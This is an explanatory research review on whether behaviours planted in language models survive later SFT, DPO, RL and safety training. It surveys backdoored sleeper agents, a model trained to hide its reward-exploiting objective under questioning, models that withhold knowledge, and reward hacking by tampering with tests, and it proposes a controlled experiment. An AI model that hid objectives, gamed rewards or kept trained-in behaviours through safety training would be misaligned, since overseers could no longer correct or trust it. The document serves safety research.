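To test whether later training could remove an existing preference, researchers used SFT to give eleven copies of Llama 3.1 8B different political leanings, then varied the mix of data in the last stage of each training sequence. More SFT brought every copy to an even balance when the new data were close to balanced. DPO on balanced data left the copies near their original leanings, and balancing the strongest leanings took a clear majority of opposing answers. For some starting leanings, no mix produced an even balance when the sequence included RL. Sequences with both DPO and RL preserved the original leanings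 most.

The objectives explain much of the contrast between SFT and DPO. Suppose a fraction $q$ of the examples for a question favour answer 1 and the rest favour answer 2. If training runs to the optimum, the final odds are

$$\text{SFT:}\quad \frac{P_1}{P_2} = \frac{q}{1-q}$$

$$\text{DPO:}\quad \log\frac{P_1}{P_2} = \log\frac{P_1^{\text{start}}}{P_2^{\text{start}}} + \frac{1}{\beta}\log\frac{q}{1-q}$$

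The starting model doesn't appear in the SFT formula, so balanced data give even odds whatever the model's original odds. In the DPO formula, balanced data make the last term zero, so the original odds remain. With $\beta$ at 0.1, a model that favours answer 1 by 9 to 1 needs about 55% opposing examples to reach even odds, and one that favours it by 99 to 1 needs about 61%. The optimum for RL with a drift penalty also depends on the starting model, because it multiplies the starting probabilities by a factor that depends on the reward.

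Because of this anchoring, DPO and RL can preserve a behaviour even when their data address it, if the data don't clearly favour an alternative. SFT on the same balanced data would remove the behaviour. Real training stages stop before reaching the optimum, so the percentages are only a guide.

Extra training could also explain why models on the routes with both DPO and RL kept more of the original leaning. Every stage before the last used the original mixture, so these models were trained towards the leaning in two stages before the last stage opposed it, while models on the shorter routes had only one such stage. Comparing DPO-then-RL with RL-then-DPO avoids this problem, and in that comparison the route ending in RL kept more of the leaning.

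Models with the same final leaning could still differ in how easily it changed. Liu and colleagues took models that leaned towards Democrats and fine-tuned them on Republican answers. Among models with three stages of training, 28% of the Democratic answers flipped if the model had leaned that way since its first stage, compared with 83% if it had originally leaned towards Republicans. The difference was smaller among models with two stages, at 26% compared with 37%. The later stages seem to have hidden some of the original leaning without removing it.

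### Order and the kind of training that comes last

Much of the apparent effect of order in these studies comes from the kind of training that follows the behaviour. In the survey experiment, the same leaning, learned at the same point, largely disappeared under balanced SFT but largely survived balanced DPO.

The last stage doesn't fully explain which behaviours survive, though. In Plaut's experiments, both stages used DPO, and safety training dominated whether it came first or last. Liu and colleagues found traces of a model's initial leaning after later stages had reversed it. What survives depends on the method and content of each stage, and on what the model had learned before.

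To separate the effect of order from that of the kind of later training, an experimenter could plant a behaviour in some models before assistant tuning and in others after it, then give half of each group further SFT and the other half RL. The two kinds of later training would need to reach the same performance on their own task, since equal numbers of steps would not mean equal learning. If early and late behaviours eroded at the same rate as each other under SFT, and likewise under RL, the kind of later training would explain the difference usually attributed to order. If the early behaviour lasted longer under both, order would have its own effect.

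## What a survival result from a model organism can show

Suppose a researcher teaches a finished assistant to switch to German after an odd phrase, puts it through safety training, and finds that the phrase still works. That result could be taken to support any of three claims:

- This behaviour survived this procedure.
- Behaviours inserted at this stage of training tend to survive.
- A harmful behaviour that arose by itself in training would survive too.

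The experiment establishes only the first. Developers mostly care about the third, and the evidence needed grows a great deal at each step.

### The evidence each claim needs

To support the first claim, the researcher needs the triggered rate before and after safety training, the rate on prompts without the trigger, and a clean model that went through the same stages. The safety training must also have a clear effect of its own, which Plaut's helpfulness stage did not.

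The second claim is about a class of behaviours, so the sample size is the number of separately made organisms, however many prompts each one answers. If $n$ organisms are drawn at random from the class and all of them keep their behaviour, the lowest survival share consistent with that result at 95% confidence is

$$p_{\min} = 0.05^{1/n}$$

If every organism tested keeps its trained-in behaviour, the 95% lower confidence bound on the share of behaviours that survive is 5% with one organism, 55% with five and 82% with fifteen. Testing a single organism on ten thousand prompts gives a precise figure for that organism but leaves the bound at 5%. Even these bounds are optimistic, because they assume the behaviours were drawn at random, and researchers choose ones that are easy to teach and score.

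Repeating one recipe with new random seeds doesn't solve this. Szablewski and colleagues retrained one family of organisms with the data in two other orders, and the scores for how easily interpretability tools could find the habit barely changed. Switching the training method changed the scores a lot, and the ranking of methods for one habit rarely held for another. Durability could easily vary in the same way. The second claim also needs matched organisms from another stage for comparison, since "inserted at this stage" means little without them.

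To support the third claim, the model organism has to resemble the natural case in the factors that determine whether a behaviour survives safety training, and nobody has a complete list of them. The alternative is to test whether misbehaviour that arose naturally in training survives, and compare the outcome with what results from model organisms predicted.

### Why one surviving behaviour is still worth having

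A developer who relies on safety training assumes it would remove a hidden behaviour if one existed. A single model organism that keeps its behaviour after safety training proves that the procedure can fail. How the behaviour got there doesn't matter for this purpose, just as a bug planted by an engineer can prove that a test suite misses bugs.

Model organisms also have an advantage over natural cases because the researcher knows the trigger. When a behaviour is unknown, clean test results could mean either that safety training worked or that nobody tried the right prompt.

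The 2024 sleeper-agent study showed that safety training can fail to remove a trained-in behaviour. Later model organisms lost similar behaviours, but this doesn't undo the finding, because a procedure that often works can still fail.

How much further a result carries depends on whether inserted behaviours are more or less durable than natural ones:

| If late-inserted behaviours are | An organism that keeps its behaviour | An organism that loses its behaviour |
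|---|---|---|
| More fragile than natural ones | Suggests natural ones would survive too | Says little about natural ones |
| More durable than natural ones | Says little about natural ones | Suggests natural ones would go too |

There are reasons to expect either bias.

### What late, narrow training leaves behind

In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025), Minder, Dumas and colleagues compared 33 model organisms with the models they came from. They ran each pair on 10,000 passages of unrelated text and averaged the difference in activations, the numbers that pass between a network's layers, at each of the first five tokens. They then translated these averages into words. At the most revealing token position, 20% to 80% of the top words related to the subject of the fine-tuning. For example, the activations of a model trained on false facts about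 baking shifted toward baking even when the model processed unrelated text.

They then gave these clues to an AI agent and let it send five prompts to the models. The agent identified the broad subject of the training for 91% of the organisms. An agent without the clues did so for 39%, using fifty prompts.

In one check that bears directly on order, they compared some organisms with the base model instead of the assistant, so the difference included all of assistant tuning as well as the narrow training that followed. The agent did about as well as before, and assistant tuning by itself left little or no readable trace. A short, narrow round of training at the end therefore stands out against everything that came before it. A habit picked up during broad training would probably not stand out in this way.

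Minder and colleagues attribute the trace to overfitting. Every fine-tuning example concerns the same subject, so the model can lower its loss by favouring that subject all the time. Cancelling the shift made three models worse at predicting the fine-tuning text and two of those three better at predicting ordinary text.

That second result suggests why a narrow behaviour trained in late might be fragile. If the shift makes a model worse on ordinary text, further training on ordinary text will tend to remove the shift and may weaken the behaviour too. But Minder and colleagues didn't train the organisms further, and a behaviour might not depend on the shift. Most of their organisms had learned false facts or general habits with no secret trigger.

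The opposite bias is also possible. A behaviour taught in isolation may involve few of the weights that later training changes, like the inputs at 90 degrees in the two-weight model. A bad behaviour that arises naturally is more likely to share weights with useful skills, so later training on those skills could weaken or maintain it.

Mixing other data into the insertion stage might make organisms more realistic, but two studies found different effects. When Minder and colleagues added one passage of ordinary text for every ten fine-tuning examples, the traces shrank substantially. With equal amounts, the agent could no longer reliably name the subject, but in one model the planted facts also weakened. Szablewski and colleagues compared organisms with matched rates and found no consistent benefit. In eight comparisons using one interpretability tool, mixing made the habit harder to find in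 two, easier in two, and made little difference in four. Some of the original effect may therefore have come from weaker learning, although the two teams also used different tools and data.

Organisms with equal rates can differ in cruder ways. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, describe two models that repeat the same false baking facts 71% of the time. One answers ordinary questions normally, and the other gets stuck repeating itself. Later training has a lot to repair in the second model, and the repair might sweep away the behaviour for reasons that would never apply to a healthy model. Wang and colleagues advise against mixing in chat data by default, whereas Minder and colleagues recommend mixing in as much unrelated data as the behaviour can tolerate. Wang and colleagues prefer to blend the organism's weights with those of the original model:

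$$W = (1-q)\,W_{\text{original}} + q\,W_{\text{organism}}$$

A lower $q$ restores more of the model's general ability and weakens the behaviour.

A little further training can weaken some behaviours that were trained in late. In *Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (October 2026), Finke, Bhatnagar and colleagues built models that withhold what they know about flaws in computer code. On the harder flaws, six versions gave the right answer at most 1% of the time. After 16 steps of training on unrelated answers written in pirate style, five of the six gave it 31% to 54% of the time.

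After those 16 steps, the five models scored about the same as the original model, which had never withheld anything and whose own score fell from 71% to 29% over the same steps, so their withholding had essentially gone. (One of the five had only followed an instruction in its prompt, and the other four had learned to withhold through training.) The sixth, which Finke and colleagues had trained to withstand this kind of treatment, stayed at 3%. With ordinary answers in place of pirate ones, it kept withholding through 384 steps and had largely stopped by 512, so a claim that a behaviour survived needs to specify the number of steps.

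All of these versions started from the same finished model, so the study can't show whether the five were fragile because they learned late in training to withhold. It does show that removing the behaviour from one of the five would be poor evidence that a safety procedure works on models where the behaviour is harder to remove.

### A hidden objective taught in three stages

The names of training stages can also be misleading. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, rebuilt a well-known Anthropic model organism whose hidden objective is to exploit supposed flaws in the system that scores its answers. For example, the model has learned that the system gives higher scores to answers with film recommendations and needless decimal places, and it adds them where they don't belong.

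| Stage | Original organism | Replication |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Documents describing the flaws | The same documents |
| 2 | SFT and RL to exploit the flaws and hide the objective | DPO to exploit the flaws |
| 3 | Adversarial training | DPO to deny the objective under questioning |

Sheshadri and colleagues started from Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, a finished assistant, so all three of their training stages came after assistant tuning. This model organism is therefore a case of late insertion, even though they call the first stage mid-training and use it to simulate extra pretraining.

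The third stage rewarded the model for concealing its objective and did not train it against exploiting the flaws. The model went on exploiting them about as often as before, while the rate at which it admitted to its objective dropped to nearly zero. This shows that a model can learn to hide an objective without giving it up, but not whether the objective would survive training meant to remove it.

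Sheshadri and colleagues trained a new low-rank adapter at each stage and froze the earlier ones. A later stage could therefore counteract what the model had already learned but not overwrite it, whereas in ordinary training every stage can change the same weights. If this objective survived a fourth stage built in the same way, the frozen adapters might be the reason.

The two organisms also responded differently to the same probes, despite having the same objective and broadly the same sequence of stages. Getting the original model to write the user's side of a conversation exposed information about the flaws in 1.2% of attempts, and getting it to describe the assistant in the third person did so in 11.4%. Both methods almost always failed in the replication.

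### Misbehaviour that nobody inserted

Models can also learn to misbehave without planted examples. In reward hacking, a model earns a high score in a way its designers did not intend, for instance by tampering with a test so that broken code passes. A model that finds such a trick during RL will use it more.

An Anthropic study from November 2025, by MacDiarmid and colleagues, examined models that had learned to reward hack in the company's own RL environments and become misaligned more generally. According to Dubiński and colleagues' summary, misalignment disappeared from chat-like tests after safety training on prompts that resembled ordinary chat. In some tests where the model worked as an agent, up to 70% of the misalignment remained.

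With a planted backdoor, the condition that triggers the behaviour exists before safety training begins, and the experiment tests whether the behaviour survives. In the Anthropic study, safety training seems to have created the condition, because it removed all of the misbehaviour in tests of one kind of task but less than a third in tests of another. A single persistence figure would therefore be meaningless for that model.

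Dubiński and colleagues produced a similar pattern on a small scale with SFT. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of which were for fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient. The model gave no misaligned answers to general questions. When a user complained of being bored on a fishing trip, 8.7% of its replies were misaligned, compared with none when the user was bored on a road trip. A researcher who didn't know about the poisonous fish recipes would have had no reason to test prompts about fishing.

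Model organisms may also differ from natural cases in the source of their training text. In another experiment, Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 to give wrong answers to trivia questions under an instruction that asked for them, then asked it general questions under the same instruction. Its replies were misaligned 11.6% of the time when the wrong answers in training were its own, and 21.6% when they came from another model. After training on its own answers, it also showed no misalignment under two similarly worded instructions. RL trains a model on its own attempts, so an organism made from another model's text might misbehave more often, and in response to more cues, than a model that picked up the habit in RL. But these experiments used only supervised training, and one of the other models they tried did not benefit from training on its own answers.

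Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026), in *It's Just a Small Weapon*, reversed the usual order by putting the good training first. They trained gpt-oss-20b, an open reasoning model, to follow a short constitution with rules to avoid harm and never game an evaluation. Then they applied RL that rewarded breaking those rules.

In one version, the model earned reward for answering harmful requests only when they were rewritten as mathematics problems, so the rewriting served as a trigger. After 60 steps, the original gpt-oss-20b gave harmful answers to 82% of new requests in this form, up from 8%, while the models with character training had reached 60%. By 120 steps, the rates were about the same. Character training slowed the learning by the same amount with or without the rule about harm, so the delay didn't come from that rule in particular.

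In the other version, the models were trained with RL on coding tasks with exploitable tests. The original model's cheating rate on new, similar tasks rose from 3% to 38%, and the models with character training also learned to cheat. On short writing tasks, which were very different from the coding tasks, the character-trained models still cheated less than the original model did after the same RL.

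This result seems to show the same pattern as the Anthropic study. Anthropic's models learned the bad behaviour first and kept it in agentic work, which the later safety training did not cover. Khursheed and colleagues' models learned the good behaviour first and kept some of it in the writing tasks, which the later RL did not cover. In both cases, the later training largely determined behaviour in the tasks it did cover. Which tasks the later stage covers may therefore matter more than the order of the stages, at least when the two stages train opposing behaviours.

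By the end of the RL that used mathematics problems, the character-trained models and the original model gave harmful answers about equally often, but Khursheed and colleagues found that their reasoning differed. Before 92% of their harmful answers, the character-trained models argued in their reasoning that their rules did not apply, compared with 34% for the original model. Safety training might affect these two kinds of model quite differently, but Khursheed and colleagues didn't report any safety training after the RL.

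Misbehaviour that arises in RL also needs its own control, since there are no planted examples to leave out. One option is to use runs that happened not to learn the reward hack. In *Shallow Beliefs* (2026), misalignment rose only in the runs that learned to reward hack. Another option is to test the model from before the RL. According to *training a misaligned reward seeker*, the checkpoint that became the reward-hacking model Hacker-Opus had never carried out an unauthorised cyberattack.

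To test the third claim directly, a researcher could take a model that had learned to reward hack in RL and use SFT on its transcripts to teach a fresh copy of the starting model to hack equally often. Both models would then go through the same safety training. If the two habits faded at the same speed across several such pairs, organisms made by SFT would be reasonable stand-ins for models that learned their habits in RL. If the SFT habit faded much faster, every result in which an organism lost its behaviour would be weaker evidence that safety training removes habits learned in RL.

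### A controlled experiment on order

None of the studies covered here has isolated the effect of order on a triggered behaviour. The following design is this reference's own proposal for doing so. It uses harmless behaviours, such as a switch to German, and builds every model from the same ingredients:

| Arm | First | Second | Third | Last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | Insertion | Assistant tuning | Neutral training | Safety training |
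| Joint | Assistant tuning with insertion mixed in | Neutral training | (nothing) | Safety training |
| Late, with a gap | Assistant tuning | Insertion | Neutral training | Safety training |
| Late, fresh | Assistant tuning | Neutral training | Insertion | Safety training |

A fifth, clean arm leaves out the insertion. The other four arms all use the same insertion examples, in the same format and at the same learning rate.

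The early arm and the late arm with a gap differ only in the order of insertion and assistant tuning. The two late arms differ only in the order of insertion and neutral training, so comparing them isolates the effect of recency.

The gap is needed because of the logarithmic fading that Souly and colleagues measured. Suppose, as in the earlier example, that a behaviour loses 10 points per tenfold increase in training, and that assistant tuning, neutral training and safety training last 1,000 steps each. Measured from 10 steps after a fresh insertion, the behaviour loses 20 points over the next 1,000 steps. It loses 3 points if measured from 1,000 steps after insertion, as in the late arm with the gap, and 1.8 points if measured from 2,000 steps, as in the early arm. Recency alone would therefore produce a difference of about 18 points between early insertion and fresh late insertion, but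 only about 1 point with the gap. Real safety training may not follow this curve, but comparing the two late arms would show how large the effect of recency is.

De la Fuente and Conmy repaired a model's science score by training it on its own answers, but training it on another model's answers did not work. The neutral stage should therefore use the model's own answers, written by the clean assistant so that they contain no trace of the behaviour. This kind of training can also weaken an inserted behaviour, so the arms have to be matched after the neutral stage, just before safety training starts.

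Matching the arms' triggered rates before safety training conflicts with giving every arm the same exposure, so the researcher has to run the experiment twice. In the first version, every arm sees the examples the same number of times, and the researcher records the triggered rate after each stage. In the second, the researcher varies the number of passes so that every arm enters safety training with a rate of about 70%, well below the ceiling. Blending weights, as Wang and colleagues do, would be a quicker way to lower the rate, but it would work cleanly only for the fresh late arm, which has had no other training since insertion.

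Safety training then runs at three learning rates, with regular measurements throughout to catch the behaviour if it vanishes and comes back. If the final triggered rate varies between seeds with a standard deviation of 20 points, detecting a 20-point difference between two arms four times out of five takes about 16 runs per arm at each learning rate. That many runs rules out large models, and testing several behaviours would multiply the number of runs again.

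The last step tests for suppression. The researcher first trains each model briefly on ordinary data to see whether the behaviour returns unaided. If it doesn't, the researcher teaches it again and counts the examples needed to reach a rate of 50%, compared with the clean arm:

$$\text{savings} = 1 - \frac{n_{\text{previously taught}}}{n_{\text{clean}}}$$

If the clean model needs 40 examples to learn a behaviour and a model previously taught it needs only 10, relearning took 75% fewer examples, and much of the original learning was probably still there. Teaching both models an unrelated new behaviour would check whether one of them learns faster in general.

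Different explanations predict different results:

| Result | Explanation it supports |
|---|---|
| The early arm keeps more than the late arm with a gap, at every learning rate | Order itself |
| The fresh late arm loses the most, and the early arm matches the late arm with a gap | Recency |
| The joint arm keeps more than both the early arm and the late arm with a gap | Learning the behaviour alongside ordinary tasks |
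| The arms differ after equal exposure but not when they start at equal rates | How well each arm learned the behaviour |
| The ranking of the arms changes with the learning rate | The size of the later updates |
| The arms end at equal rates but differ in savings | Order affects how much is hidden, not how much still shows |

More than one of these could be true at once. Survival might be 5 points higher in the early arm than in the late arm with a gap, and at least 20 points lower in the fresh late arm than in either. Order would then have an effect, but recency would have a much larger one. If survival in the early arm and the late arm with a gap differs by only a few points for every behaviour, and there were enough runs to detect a 20-point difference, any effect of order is too small to explain the large disagreements between published organisms.
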